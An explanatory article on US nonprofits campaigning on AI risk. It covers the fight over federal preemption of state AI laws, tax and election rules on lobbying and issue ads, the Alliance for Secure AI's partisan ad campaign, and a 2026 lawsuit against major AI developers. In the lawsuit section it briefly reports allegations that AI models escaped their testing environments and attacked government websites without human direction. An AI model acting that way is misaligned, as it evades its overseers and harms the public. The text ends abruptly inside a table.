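# Advocacy nonprofits on AI risk in US politics: campaigns across party lines, advertising and the fight over state AI laws

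## The groups, the rules they work under and what preemption means

Since 2025, a number of American nonprofits have campaigned for binding safety rules on advanced artificial intelligence. Some were founded by people who fear that the most capable systems could help people build weapons or escape human control. Others came to AI from older causes such as child safety and consumer protection. They lobby Republicans and Democrats, buy advertising, commission polls and spend money on elections, in some cases through sister organizations. Much of this activity has concerned whether Congress should let the states keep writing AI laws or stop them.

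Preemption became an issue because Congress had passed almost no AI legislation. In April 2025 it passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires social media platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images, including deepfakes, when the person shown asks. No general federal AI statute followed, and the states acted on their own. In 2025, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), legislators introduced AI bills in all 50 states, Washington D.C., Puerto Rico and the U.S. Virgin Islands, and 38 states adopted or enacted some. Many AI companies and the Trump administration object to this "patchwork" and want one national standard. The nonprofits reply that a federal law that only overrides state rules would leave the industry with hardly any.

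### The state laws at stake

State AI laws cover a wide range of subjects. The Cato Institute's *States remain AI regulatory leader* cites North Dakota's ban on stalking or harassing someone with an AI-powered robot and Oregon's ban on AI agents using titles such as registered nurse. *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws* reports that Utah's legislature passed a bill in 2026 that forbids platforms to distribute nonconsensual, sexually explicit deepfakes, and another that stops health insurers from using AI to deny care without a doctor's input. Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects performers against AI imitations of their voices. A 2025 California law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

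Two state laws cover the AI systems that most worry the AI-risk groups. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to frontier developers, companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The largest must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state and may not punish employees who raise safety concerns. New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) imposes similar duties but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

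Neither of these was law in May 2025, when a ten-year block on state AI laws first came before Congress, so the early fight was as much about laws states might pass later as about those they had already passed. Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025) described both Democratic-led and Republican-led states developing laws against consumer harms. A federal bill aimed at California could therefore easily override a law that a Republican governor supported.

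### Moratorium, floor and ceiling

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same matter. *Preemption*, a guide for public health workers (Mermin, 2009), uses airbags as an example. If a federal statute requires them in all new passenger cars, New Hampshire cannot let carmakers leave them out. But the term covers arrangements with very different results, which are easiest to see with a hypothetical law.

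Say the state of Jefferson requires every frontier developer to report any serious safety incident to its attorney general within three days and to hire an outside auditor once a year.

Congress could pass a ten-year moratorium. Jefferson's law would stay in the statute book, but the attorney general could not enforce it. A developer would not have to report incidents to her and could dismiss its auditor. No federal requirements would replace these reporting and auditing duties. The law would become enforceable again after ten years unless Congress acted further.

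Congress could instead write a federal floor, which would require developers to report incidents to a federal agency within fifteen days and let states go further. Jefferson's three-day deadline would survive because it is stricter, and so would its audit requirement. In a neighboring state that had allowed thirty days, developers would have to report within fifteen, and in states with no law they would have to report for the first time.

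With a federal ceiling, the same fifteen-day rule becomes the most that any state may demand, so Jefferson can no longer enforce its three-day deadline. The audit requirement stays in force if Congress displaces state rules on "incident reporting", but not if it displaces state rules on "the safety of frontier models", even though Congress itself has required no audit. A bill's effect on the states therefore depends more on the clause that defines which state laws it displaces than on its main duty.

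The moratorium proposed in 2025 as part of H.R. 1, the budget bill, had a broad clause of this sort. According to the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, it would have blocked enforcement of every state or city rule written specifically for AI or automated decision-making. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

Mermin admits that "ceiling" is slightly misleading, because states may not go below the federal standard either. His example is the federal pesticide law, which voids any state labeling rule that differs from the federal one. A state could not require the word "poison" in red letters unless the federal regulator required exactly the same.

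Congress can preempt state law expressly, or courts can infer that it meant to. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) divides implied preemption into field preemption, where federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves no room for state rules, and conflict preemption, where nobody can obey both laws or the state law obstructs Congress's purpose. If a federal statute told developers to keep incident reports confidential and Jefferson told them to publish, the state rule would be preempted even if Congress had never mentioned the states. Legislators who want to protect state law therefore add a savings clause. Duke University (2022) defines a floor as express preemption plus a savings clause for stricter state laws. Legislators can also add a sunset, a date on which the section or the whole act repeals itself. A ceiling with a sunset comes close to a moratorium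 that also imposes some federal duties.

The argument over floors and ceilings is much older than AI. Mermin writes that businesses tend to want ceilings, while environmental and public health advocates tend to want floors. He describes floors as the norm in the civil rights laws of the 1960s and the environmental laws of the 1970s, and says ceilings became common later. The same argument occurs in privacy law. *Ceiling or floor*, from the IAPP, the privacy profession's association, describes a conflict between sparing companies a growing patchwork of state laws and keeping any state protection that goes beyond the federal minimum.

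The case for uniform rules is serious, and even opponents of the moratorium have granted it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) opposed the 2025 clause, but in a report that June it accepted that preemption would "in principle" help to make rules consistent, simplify compliance, spare small firms high costs and make the law clearer to businesses and consumers (ARI, 2025). According to Mermin, sceptics answer that companies complain of a "patchwork" when only one or two states have acted, and that businesses have coped with differing state laws for decades. This reply is only partly right for AI. With 38 states legislating in a single year, rules on deepfakes, chatbots and insurance clearly form a patchwork. State laws on catastrophic risk hardly did at the end of 2025, when only California and New York had frontier statutes, and those were similar.

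Opponents of a ceiling chiefly fear that it will be set low. Mermin gives the example of a short federal clause that for decades kept states and towns from restricting cigarette advertising on health grounds, even near schools, while tobacco companies lobbied in Washington to keep the federal rules weak. He reports that sceptics of ceilings believe the companies that ask for uniform regulation really want none. Alvarez (2025) argued against both devices in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, written for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, when House Republican leaders were considering putting such a clause in the annual defense authorization bill. Congress can hardly let that bill fail, so it is a convenient place for a clause that might not pass on its own.

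### The groups

The Future of Life Institute, a charity that the physicist Max Tegmark and four others started in 2014, is the oldest of the organizations founded over concerns about advanced AI. It became widely known in March 2023 for an open letter whose signatories called on laboratories to pause training the strongest systems for at least six months. Most of its wealth comes from a 2021 gift by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who donated tokens then worth about $665 million. The institute has the most far-reaching aim of the five groups, a ban on developing superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

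The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode have focused more on particular bills. The Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research charity led by Dan Hendrycks. Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020, while in high school, as a youth campaign against unfair algorithms. Both organizations sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required frontier developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and Encode then backed the transparency act he signed a year later.

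ARI focuses mainly on Congress. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman and Defense Department official, launched it in March 2024 with the technology entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend, as a nonpartisan group independent of the technology industry. Carson is president and Gastfriend is executive director. Its agenda is broader than catastrophic risk, and it has supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act, export controls on advanced chips, and bills to prepare workers for AI. The Alliance for Secure AI, founded in 2025, is the youngest of the five groups and concentrates on public opinion. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist from Texas, leads the Alliance.

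Their allies want other things from AI law. Common Sense Media, which rates films, games and apps for parents, wants protection for children who talk to chatbots. Public Citizen, the consumer group that Ralph Nader founded in 1971, wants companies to answer for harm to their customers. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, sees AI companions as a threat to marriage and childhood. These organizations could all oppose a moratorium on state laws that offered no federal rules in return, even if they disagreed about extinction and much else. A ceiling that came with real federal duties would be more likely to divide them. A group that mainly wants a strong federal rule for frontier developers might accept limits on the states to get one, while a child-safety group with laws already in force in many states would have more to lose.

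Election money goes through separate groups, mainly the Public First network, which Carson helps lead, and Leading the Future, an opposing super PAC backed by AI investors and executives. The nonprofits' own funding sources are only partly public because of the groups' legal forms.

### What each legal form may do and must disclose

American tax law classifies nonprofits by the paragraph under which they claim exemption. Chung (2025) explains the rules to members of Congress in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*.

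A 501(c)(3) is a charity, and its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. It must stay out of election campaigns. If it supports or opposes a candidate, it may lose its exemption, and it may owe a tax of 10 percent of what it spent doing so, plus another 100 percent if it does not correct the violation in time. It may lobby within limits. It must give the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) the names of its large donors, generally those who gave $5,000 or more in the year, but it can leave the names out of the public version of the filing. The exception is private foundations, which get their money from a few sources and whose donors' names are public.

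A 501(c)(4), or social welfare group, may lobby without limit, and the IRS accepts lobbying as its primary activity so long as the legislation fits the group's purpose. It may also do election work if that is not its primary activity. No fixed percentage determines what counts as primary, so the IRS weighs spending, staff time and other circumstances case by case. The IRS proposed clearer rules in 2013 but never finished them after receiving a record number of public comments, and Congress has since barred it from spending money on new ones. Donors to a 501(c)(4) generally can't deduct their gifts, but they have considerable privacy. Since 2020, these groups have reported the size of large gifts to the IRS without the donors' names, which they only have to keep in their own files.

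Many causes therefore have both a charity, which raises tax-deductible donations for research and education, and a 501(c)(4), which lobbies. The Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund are one such pair. Setting up the 501(c)(4) early is prudent because a charity that loses its exemption through too much lobbying cannot then become one.

The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* traces super PACs, which exist to influence elections, to two court rulings in 2010. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on calls to elect or defeat federal candidates, but it may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but this disclosure is often incomplete. When a 501(c)(4) gives $1 million to a super PAC, the report lists the 501(c)(4) as the donor, and the people who supplied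 the money can stay unknown.

### The lobbying cap, worked through

The basic limit on charities is vague, allowing lobbying only as "no substantial part" of their activities. Since 1976, most charities have been able to choose a numerical limit instead, under section 501(h). The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* presents this limit as a table, in which the percentage allowed falls in steps as spending rises. Up to a quarter of the total allowance may go to grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to press legislators on a particular bill. For a charity that spends $3 million a year on its exempt purposes, the limits are calculated as follows.

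| Slice of annual spending | Rate, all lobbying | Allowed | Rate, grassroots | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 | 5% | $25,000 |
| Second $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 | 3.75% | $18,750 |
| Third $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 | 2.5% | $12,500 |
| Remaining $1,500,000 | 5% | $75,000 | 1.25% | $18,750 |
| Total | | $300,000 | | $75,000 |

The charity may spend up to $300,000 on lobbying, including no more than $75,000 on grassroots lobbying. If it spends $175,000 on advertisements that tell viewers to call their senators, it exceeds the grassroots limit by $100,000 and owes a 25 percent tax on the excess, or $25,000. If it regularly exceeds either limit by more than half, measured over four years, it can lose its tax exemption. The total allowance stops growing at $1 million, including $250,000 for grassroots lobbying, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million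 a year.

Television advertising can use up $75,000 very quickly, so a charity that wants to reach millions of people about AI has a strong reason to make advertisements that fall outside the narrow legal definition of grassroots lobbying. Under the general test in the Treasury regulation, listed in the eCFR as *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, an advertisement counts only if it refers to specific legislation, reflects a view on it and encourages the audience to act.

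An advertisement "encourages" action, in the technical sense used here, if it tells people to contact a legislator, prints a legislator's phone number or address, or supplies a petition. It also does so if it names a legislator who will vote on the bill and identifies that person as opposed to the advertisement's position, as undecided, as a member of the committee that will consider the bill, or as the viewer's own representative. Expressing anger about a bill is not enough. In one official example, an advertisement attacks a farm bill and complains that most senators from the Farm Belt are "inexplicably in favor" of it. The advertisement is not lobbying because it doesn't single out any senator, but it would be if it stated that Senator Y favored the bill.

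So a charity could run an advertisement in which a mother warns that Congress may void her state's law on chatbots and children. It could call the bill a disgrace and still record the whole cost as public education. If it adds "Call Senator Smith", the cost counts against the $75,000. "Public education" is a tax category here, and an advertisement can qualify for it even if it is as one-sided as a campaign spot.

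Research has its own exemption. A report may take sides on a bill and still count as nonpartisan analysis if it sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own judgment and does not directly ask them to contact legislators. But charities have to watch how such material is used later. If an organization sends a partisan report on a bill to 50 people, then two months later mails it to 10,000 with a letter asking them to write to their senators, the cost of both the report and the letter can count as grassroots lobbying, including costs from up to six months before the mailing.

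The Treasury has closed part of the gap for advertisements that run shortly before a vote. In the two weeks before a legislature or full committee votes on a highly publicized bill, the IRS presumes that a paid mass-media advertisement is grassroots lobbying if it takes a view on the bill's general subject and either refers to the bill or urges the public to contact legislators about that subject. A line such as "Support the President's plan" is then enough to trigger the presumption, even without a phone number or a senator's name. The charity can rebut the presumption by showing that it regularly runs such advertisements regardless of what Congress is doing, or that the timing was unrelated to the vote.

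The rule does not cover the same advertisement run three weeks before the vote, or one about a bill that the general public has barely heard of, which might well include a clause deep inside a budget act. In another official example, a charity advertises against a gun bill just before a scheduled committee vote, and public pressure forces the sponsors to withdraw the bill. Because no vote takes place, none of the advertisements counts as lobbying. The rule also limits "mass media" to television, radio, billboards and general-circulation newspapers and magazines, so it does not cover online video.

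These precise rules apply only to charities that have chosen the numerical limit. Chung cites an estimate that less than 2 percent of eligible charities have done so. The rest are subject to the "no substantial part" test, under which courts have treated general appeals to the public as lobbying even when they mentioned no bill. The choice of test therefore matters a great deal to a charity that plans to advertise on a current political issue. Neither test applies to a 501(c)(4), so its ads can show a senator's phone number.

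### Advertisements that name a candidate

Election law adds a separate set of dates, which apply to both charities and 501(c)(4)s. An issue ad discusses a policy, or a politician's stand on it, without asking for a vote for or against anyone. For most of the year a nonprofit can broadcast one without telling the FEC, but close to an election the ad may count as an "electioneering communication". The FEC's *Making electioneering communications* defines this as a broadcast, cable or satellite ad that refers to a clearly identified federal candidate, runs within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election, and can reach at least 50,000 people in the district or state where the candidate is running. The ad doesn't have to name the candidate, and a phrase like "your Representative" is enough.

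The sponsor's intentions do not matter. Alliance for Justice (2018), which advises nonprofits on advocacy law, gives the example of an Indiana radio spot from September 2018 that said "Tell Senator Donnelly to vote no on Brett Kavanaugh". The spot was about a Supreme Court nomination, but it counted because Donnelly was up for reelection. A 501(c)(3) that ran a similar spot about an AI bill would fall under both sets of rules. It would have to count the spending against its grassroots lobbying allowance and report the advertisement to the FEC.

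Such advertisements are legal, but a group that spends more than $10,000 on them in a calendar year must report them within 24 hours and give details of people who donated for that purpose, according to the law firm Wiley's *Countdown to the 2026 Midterm Election* (2026). That does not include donors who gave for the group's general work. The window for the general election of November 3, 2026 opens on September 4, according to the FEC's *Electioneering communications periods*. Primaries fall on different dates in different states, so a nonprofit with a national campaign faces a series of 30-day windows through the spring and summer before then. None of these windows applies to advertisements that run only online.

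## The Alliance for Secure AI and its separate advertisements for right and left

The Alliance for Secure AI launched in June 2025 and began a six-figure television campaign in the Washington area on June 30, the day before the Senate voted on the ten-year moratorium. It ran one advertisement on conservative cable channels and another on liberal ones. Other AI-risk groups have also tried to win over both parties, but few have separated their audiences so openly.

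### Steinhauser and his staff

Brendan Steinhauser, the Alliance's founder and chief executive, came to AI from Republican politics. According to The Alliance for Secure AI's *Staff*, he directed federal and state campaigns at FreedomWorks, a conservative group that organized local activists for the Tea Party, the movement against taxes and federal spending that began in 2009. He was the lead organizer of the Taxpayer March on Washington that September. In 2012 he and his wife Randan founded a political consulting firm, and in 2014 he ran Senator John Cornyn's reelection campaign. He has also worked for the Texas congressmen Dan Crenshaw and Michael McCaul. He sits on the board of the AI Policy Institute, which is known for its opinion polls about AI.

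The older AI-risk groups had little of this experience, and Brad Carson of ARI had served in Congress as a Democrat. Steinhauser could approach Republican offices as someone who had helped elect their colleagues. He also knew how to turn a widespread but unorganized worry into pressure on Congress, as the Tea Party groups had done with worry about federal spending.

The Alliance describes its work as public education. International Business Times' *Shifting the Narrative*, a promotional profile from September 2025, lists the Alliance's intended audiences as the public, policymakers and journalists. In the profile, Steinhauser complains that companies sell AI as "a miracle cure for business, productivity, and even human happiness". The staff list fits the aim of public education, since six of the ten people on it work in communications, press, design or social media. Two work on policy, and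 none has a technical research job.

Steinhauser hired from both parties, which gave the Alliance staff who knew how to write for both Fox News and MSNBC audiences. Anang Mittal, who runs the creative work, was head of digital for the Speaker of the House and before that creative director for Mitch McConnell, the Republican Senate leader. The press secretary, Stephanie Justice, worked for the Democratic National Committee during the 2024 election. The policy director, Riki Parikh, advised two Democratic senators and worked in public affairs at Meta and LinkedIn. The communications director, Peyton Hornberger, came from Young Americans for Liberty, a libertarian youth organization.

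### What is known about the money

GuideStar, a directory of nonprofits, lists the Alliance under the legal name Future Tech Insights Inc. Granted's *Future Tech Insights Inc*, an entry in a database for grant seekers, gives a San Francisco address, a 501(c)(3) ruling from 2025, and assets, annual income and annual revenue of $100,000 each. These identical round figures look more like an estimate for a new organization than the accounts of a working year. They can hardly describe the group that bought the June advertisements, because a six-figure campaign would have used up the whole income, leaving nothing for salaries. Most of the money probably came in after the period the entry covers, or through another organization.

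The entry does not identify any donors, and the Alliance does not have to name them publicly. This matters because opponents of AI regulation often attack the movement's funding. In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured. Fortune (2025) reported that he relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has documented hundreds of groups that want strict rules or moratoriums. She traces much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time. The donors include the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX.

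Nobody can confirm or rule out this charge for the Alliance without its donors' names. A full list would show whether the Alliance, which has a Tea Party founder, depends on the same donors as the groups it is supposed to differ from, but it would not prove Sacks right about public opinion, since rich donors can pay to publicize a worry that many people already have.

The Alliance has since added a lobbying arm. In January 2026, the Alliance for Secure AI Action (2026) filed a federal lobbying report, which Steinhauser signed as chief executive. The group's registration dates from October 27, 2025, almost four months after the television campaign began. The June spots therefore came from a charity and were subject to the limits on charities' lobbying.

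### The two spots

The Hill's *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025) described both spots on the day they first ran.

| | Conservative spot | Liberal spot |
|---|---|---|
| Channels | Fox News, Newsmax | MSNBC, CNN |
| Speakers | Senator Ted Cruz, Elon Musk, Steve Bannon | Ezra Klein, Senator Bernie Sanders |
| Harm they describe | Robots wiping out humanity; tech workers losing their jobs | Upheaval in the labor market; people losing the jobs they have today |
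| Request in the quoted lines | None | None |

The conservative spot opens on Cruz's podcast, where he asks Musk for the odds of "killer robots annihilating humanity" and Musk answers "Likely 20 percent." Bannon, the former Trump strategist who hosts a populist talk show, then warns that tech companies mean eliminating human workers when they talk about productivity. In the liberal spot, Klein, a *New York Times* podcaster, predicts that AI will disrupt labor markets more than anything ever has. Sanders tells viewers that their current jobs will be gone in 10 or 15 years.

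Job loss appears in the Alliance's advertisements for both the right and the left, but the danger that humanity might not survive appears only in the lines for Fox and Newsmax.

None of the quoted lines mentions the moratorium or asks viewers to call a senator. The tax rules gave the Alliance a good reason to leave these things out. A spot that only warns about AI doesn't refer to a bill or urge people to contact legislators, so the IRS would not presume it to be grassroots lobbying, even on the eve of a vote. A charity that has chosen the numerical limit on lobbying would need to spend $5 million a year on its exempt purposes before its grassroots allowance reached $100,000, the minimum for a six-figure campaign. A new organization could buy a campaign of this size far more safely as public education than as lobbying.

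But this restraint makes the message less useful, because a viewer alarmed by Musk's estimate would not have learned from his words that the Senate was about to vote on whether states could regulate AI.

### Why the Alliance used other people's voices

A narrator speaks for the sponsor, and hardly any viewer in June 2025 had a reason to trust the Alliance, which was less than a month old. Bannon and Sanders already had their audiences' trust. They had also made their remarks elsewhere and for their own reasons, so the warnings did not sound like lines the Alliance had paid someone to read. A Newsmax viewer inclined to dismiss AI regulation as a liberal cause would find that harder to do when the warning came from Bannon.

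Musk's words may be more persuasive because he owned an AI company, and people tend to believe a businessman who admits that his own product could be dangerous. Some critics of the industry instead think that such predictions make the technology seem more powerful and help its makers raise money. Only an experiment that compared the same warning from a partisan and from a narrator could measure the advantage of using a partisan, and the campaign did not include one.

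Borrowed clips can also mislead, because they show a politician talking about a danger but give little indication of what he wants the government to do. The Alliance opposed the moratorium, yet its conservative spot began with the voice of Cruz, who was then the moratorium's best-known supporter in the Senate. He only asks a question in the clip, but a viewer could easily take him for an ally of the Alliance.

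### Why the Alliance advertised in Washington

Washington would have been a poor place to advertise if the Alliance had wanted voters to press undecided senators. District of Columbia residents have no senators, and Democrats held all four Senate seats in neighboring Maryland and Virginia. The undecided Republicans represented other states.

But congressional staff, agency officials, lobbyists and political reporters live in the area, and legislators spend much of their working week there. A legislative assistant who briefs a senator on one clause of a budget bill can affect that senator's vote more than thousands of viewers in another state. Buying airtime locally also costs far less than buying it on the same channels nationwide. Reporters who cover Congress can also write about a campaign they see on television. The Hill, which is read throughout the Capitol, covered this one on its first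 day.

The Alliance for Secure AI later started *The Alliance AI Brief*, a weekly newsletter for policymakers and staff who work on federal and state AI legislation.

The campaign could have made AI risk seem a safer subject for Republican offices, since Bannon and Musk were talking about it on Fox. But because the ads ran in Washington, they could not have shown senators that voters in their home states cared. The Senate also voted on the campaign's second day, which left the ads little time to change anyone's mind.

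### Did the Alliance tell each side what it wanted to hear?

A group that runs separate advertisements for right and left can be accused of telling each audience what it wants to hear. If conservatives hear about killer robots and liberals about jobs, both may agree that AI is dangerous but want different things done about it. The usual reply is that only the messengers differ and the policy request is the same for everyone.

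The quoted lines do not support the harshest version of the complaint, because they do not contradict each other. The Alliance could have shown either ad to the other audience without embarrassment. Bannon's attack on companies that eliminate workers would suit a Sanders rally. The Alliance also did not hide the difference between the ads. It ran both in the same city, where a press secretary who monitors Fox and CNN at work could see both and a reporter could describe them side by side.

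The complaint has more merit when it concerns what the liberal lines omit. Steinhauser later stressed catastrophic risk and loss of control over AI, but someone who heard only Klein and Sanders would think the group was mainly worried about employment. That viewer might favor retraining programs or a tax on automation and have no opinion on whether companies should test models for dangerous abilities.

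The Alliance for Secure AI asks both parties for the same things. It opposed the moratorium whichever party it was addressing, and *Our Priorities*, its single page for all readers, calls for baseline standards for evaluating advanced models before and after deployment. But a viewer could not have worked out the request for standards from the quoted lines of the advertisements. These standards also fit the conservative advertisement better. Testing whether a model behaves as its developer intended might reduce the danger that Musk described, but it would not help a worker whose employer replaces her with a model that passes the test.

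### JobLoss.ai

In March 2026 the Alliance returned to job loss, the harm raised in both advertisements, when it launched JobLoss.ai, a website that keeps a running total of layoffs linked to AI. According to *Four tools that measure AI's impact on the job market*, a review on a software company's blog, the site counts mass layoffs since January 1, 2025 in which AI was a material factor, using reports by the Associated Press, Reuters, CNBC and other large news outlets. By June 2026 the total had passed 125,000 jobs.

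The tracker counts layoffs that companies and reporters attribute to AI, and its total can be too high or too low. A layoff with several causes qualifies if AI was one material cause, and an executive who hired too many people may prefer to credit AI because that sounds more forward-looking to investors. The tracker misses small layoffs that no large outlet reports, as well as jobs that companies never advertise because software now does the work. It also doesn't subtract any jobs that AI creates.

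Other counts are similar. The Office of Rep. Foushee (2025), a North Carolina Democrat, reported in December 2025 that employers had cited AI for 54,694 job losses that year. For the first half of 2026, Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count of more than 100,000 from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks announced layoffs. Together these come to roughly 155,000, somewhat more than the Alliance's figure for about the same period, so there is no sign that the Alliance inflated its total.

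The JobLoss.ai counter only goes up, so it gives no sense of scale. Foushee's office noted that U.S. employers added a net 119,000 jobs in September 2025 alone. JobLoss.ai took almost a year and a half to reach a similar number. The count is good evidence that employers have begun to cite AI when they dismiss people, but much weaker evidence for Klein's forecast that AI will disrupt work more than anything before it.

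### Testing, a federal floor and a lawsuit

In 2026 the Alliance asked for several different things. In May Steinhauser signed a letter to Trump with Bannon, the activist Amy Kremer and others. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), more than 60 of the president's allies urged him to have the most powerful models tested and approved before release. The Alliance had used Bannon's voice in its advertisement eleven months earlier. Requiring approval goes further than setting baseline standards for evaluation because it lets the government block a release.

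The Alliance sounded more conciliatory in June, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill. The bill combined safety duties for large frontier developers with a three-year preemption of state laws on developing AI models. Mollenkamp reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* that Steinhauser praised the attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed the preemption. The Alliance wanted federal law to set a minimum standard, and Steinhauser said, "A national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts."

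He argued that states had already done far more on child safety and consumer protection. This example was less convincing than the principle, because the draft exempted state laws on the use or deployment of AI, which would include many such rules. Other opponents replied that the clause would apply more broadly in practice than it appeared to.

The Alliance also took a middle position on enforcement. The draft required outside auditors, licensed by a federal center, to check the developers. NetChoice, a technology industry group, called the auditing regime aggressive. Steinhauser, the head of the Alliance's lobbying arm according to *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026), said that doing without such auditors would be riskier. He thanked the sponsors for taking the issue seriously, while the presidents of two national unions answered the draft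 with a "hard no".

Five months later, on November 12, the Alliance sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court, nine days after the midterm elections. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* lists Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund as the other plaintiffs.

Their case rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court order a company to stop an unlawful or unfair business practice. They allege that the companies are creating a public nuisance. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* summarizes their claim that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of property, including computer systems. Head Topics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*, a digest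 of news reports, says the groups had to divert resources from other planned work, by their own account. They probably mention this because private parties can sue under the law only if they have lost money or property themselves. The Alliance may have a harder time arguing this than its partners, since it was founded to deal with the dangers of advanced AI.

The plaintiffs want a judge to stop the five companies from developing or deploying new models until safety measures catch up. People could still use existing versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

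Much of the evidence resembles the 2025 advertisements. The plaintiffs quote industry leaders, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has put the chance of AI going very badly at one in four, and Musk, whose 20 percent figure appeared in the conservative advertisement and whose company is now a defendant. In court, these statements help to show that the companies knew of a danger, but a forecast about AI in general does not prove that any particular model will cause harm.

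The plaintiffs' firmer evidence comes from recent incidents. According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, they describe models that escaped their testing environments and attacked government websites without human direction. Interference with other people's computers is much closer to an ordinary nuisance than extinction is. But a judge could issue a narrower order, such as one requiring safer testing, without restricting development. An order against five companies would also not bind their competitors, and the Trump administration has resisted large-scale regulation partly because it fears falling behind China. Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond.

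In September 2025 Politico called the Alliance a "bipartisan nonprofit trying to push a middle-ground approach to AI guardrails". "Bipartisan" still fits a group that signs letters with Bannon and joins lawsuits with Public Citizen. "Middle-ground" fits its position on the June bill, which would have let companies continue under audit, but not the lawsuit.

The suit was arguably moderate, given how much had changed in a year. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models by the time the groups sued, and Altman, Amodei and Musk had all voiced support for an industry-wide slowdown. Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, had asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight.

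OpenAI could meet Florida's condition by accepting an overseer, but the nonprofits' condition depends on a scientific advance, because they maintain in the same complaint that "there is no reliable method to control" these systems. If they are right, nobody knows when the freeze would end. Their request is therefore closer to the Future of Life Institute's proposed ban on superintelligence than to the audits Steinhauser supported five months earlier.

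## The ten-year moratorium in the 2025 budget bill

In June 2025 the Alliance and well over a hundred other organizations were fighting the ten-year moratorium, one subsection of a 940-page bill on taxes and spending. IAPP reported that Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee had published the moratorium on May 11, two days before the committee took up the bill. Seven weeks later the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, although its supporters had seemed to have a majority on the morning before the vote.

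### From a think tank's idea to the House bill

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, proposed a "learning period moratorium" on AI rules in May 2024. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* traces the idea's path to Congress. When the Trump administration invited comments on its AI Action Plan in early 2025, OpenAI, Meta, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz asked for some form of preemption of state laws. OpenAI and Google also wanted a national framework, though OpenAI's would have been voluntary. The trade group TechNet's request was closest to the eventual clause, but it asked for a pause only on state laws about developing frontier models, and only until national standards existed.

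The House clause covered state rules on hiring, rents and deepfakes as well as frontier models, and it set no federal standards to replace them. Representative Jay Obernolte, one of its main supporters in the House, had told a technology conference that February, "We can't preempt something with nothing."

Accounts differ on who in the industry pushed for the moratorium. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) calls it the top priority of major companies including Microsoft and Meta. A tech lobbyist who opposed it told Obsolete that it was a "fluke" from Andreessen Horowitz, and that the larger companies wanted it but thought it too greedy to request directly. Both accounts could be true, since a company that would not have proposed the moratorium could still lobby for it once it was in the bill.

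Before the floor vote, the drafters limited the clause to AI in interstate commerce and exempted state laws with criminal penalties, according to IAPP. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 to 214. On June 3, Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, said publicly that she had not known the clause was there. She threatened to vote against the bill if it came back from the Senate with the moratorium. Republican leaders had to take her threat seriously because the bill had passed by only one vote.

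### How the budget rules changed the text

Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, where Republicans held 53 seats. They therefore used budget reconciliation, which lets a bill on taxes and spending pass with a simple majority. Every provision in such a bill must satisfy the Byrd rule, which excludes provisions with too little effect on federal revenue or spending. The Senate parliamentarian, the chamber's adviser on procedure, judges which provisions qualify. A plain ban on enforcing state laws neither raises nor spends money, so the House text was unlikely to qualify.

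Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, dealt with this by tying the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.5 billion fund for internet connections in places that lack them. The bill would add $500 million to the fund for AI infrastructure.

| Version (2025) | Length | How it would bind a state | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| House committee, May 11 | 10 years | Direct ban on enforcement | Technology-neutral laws |
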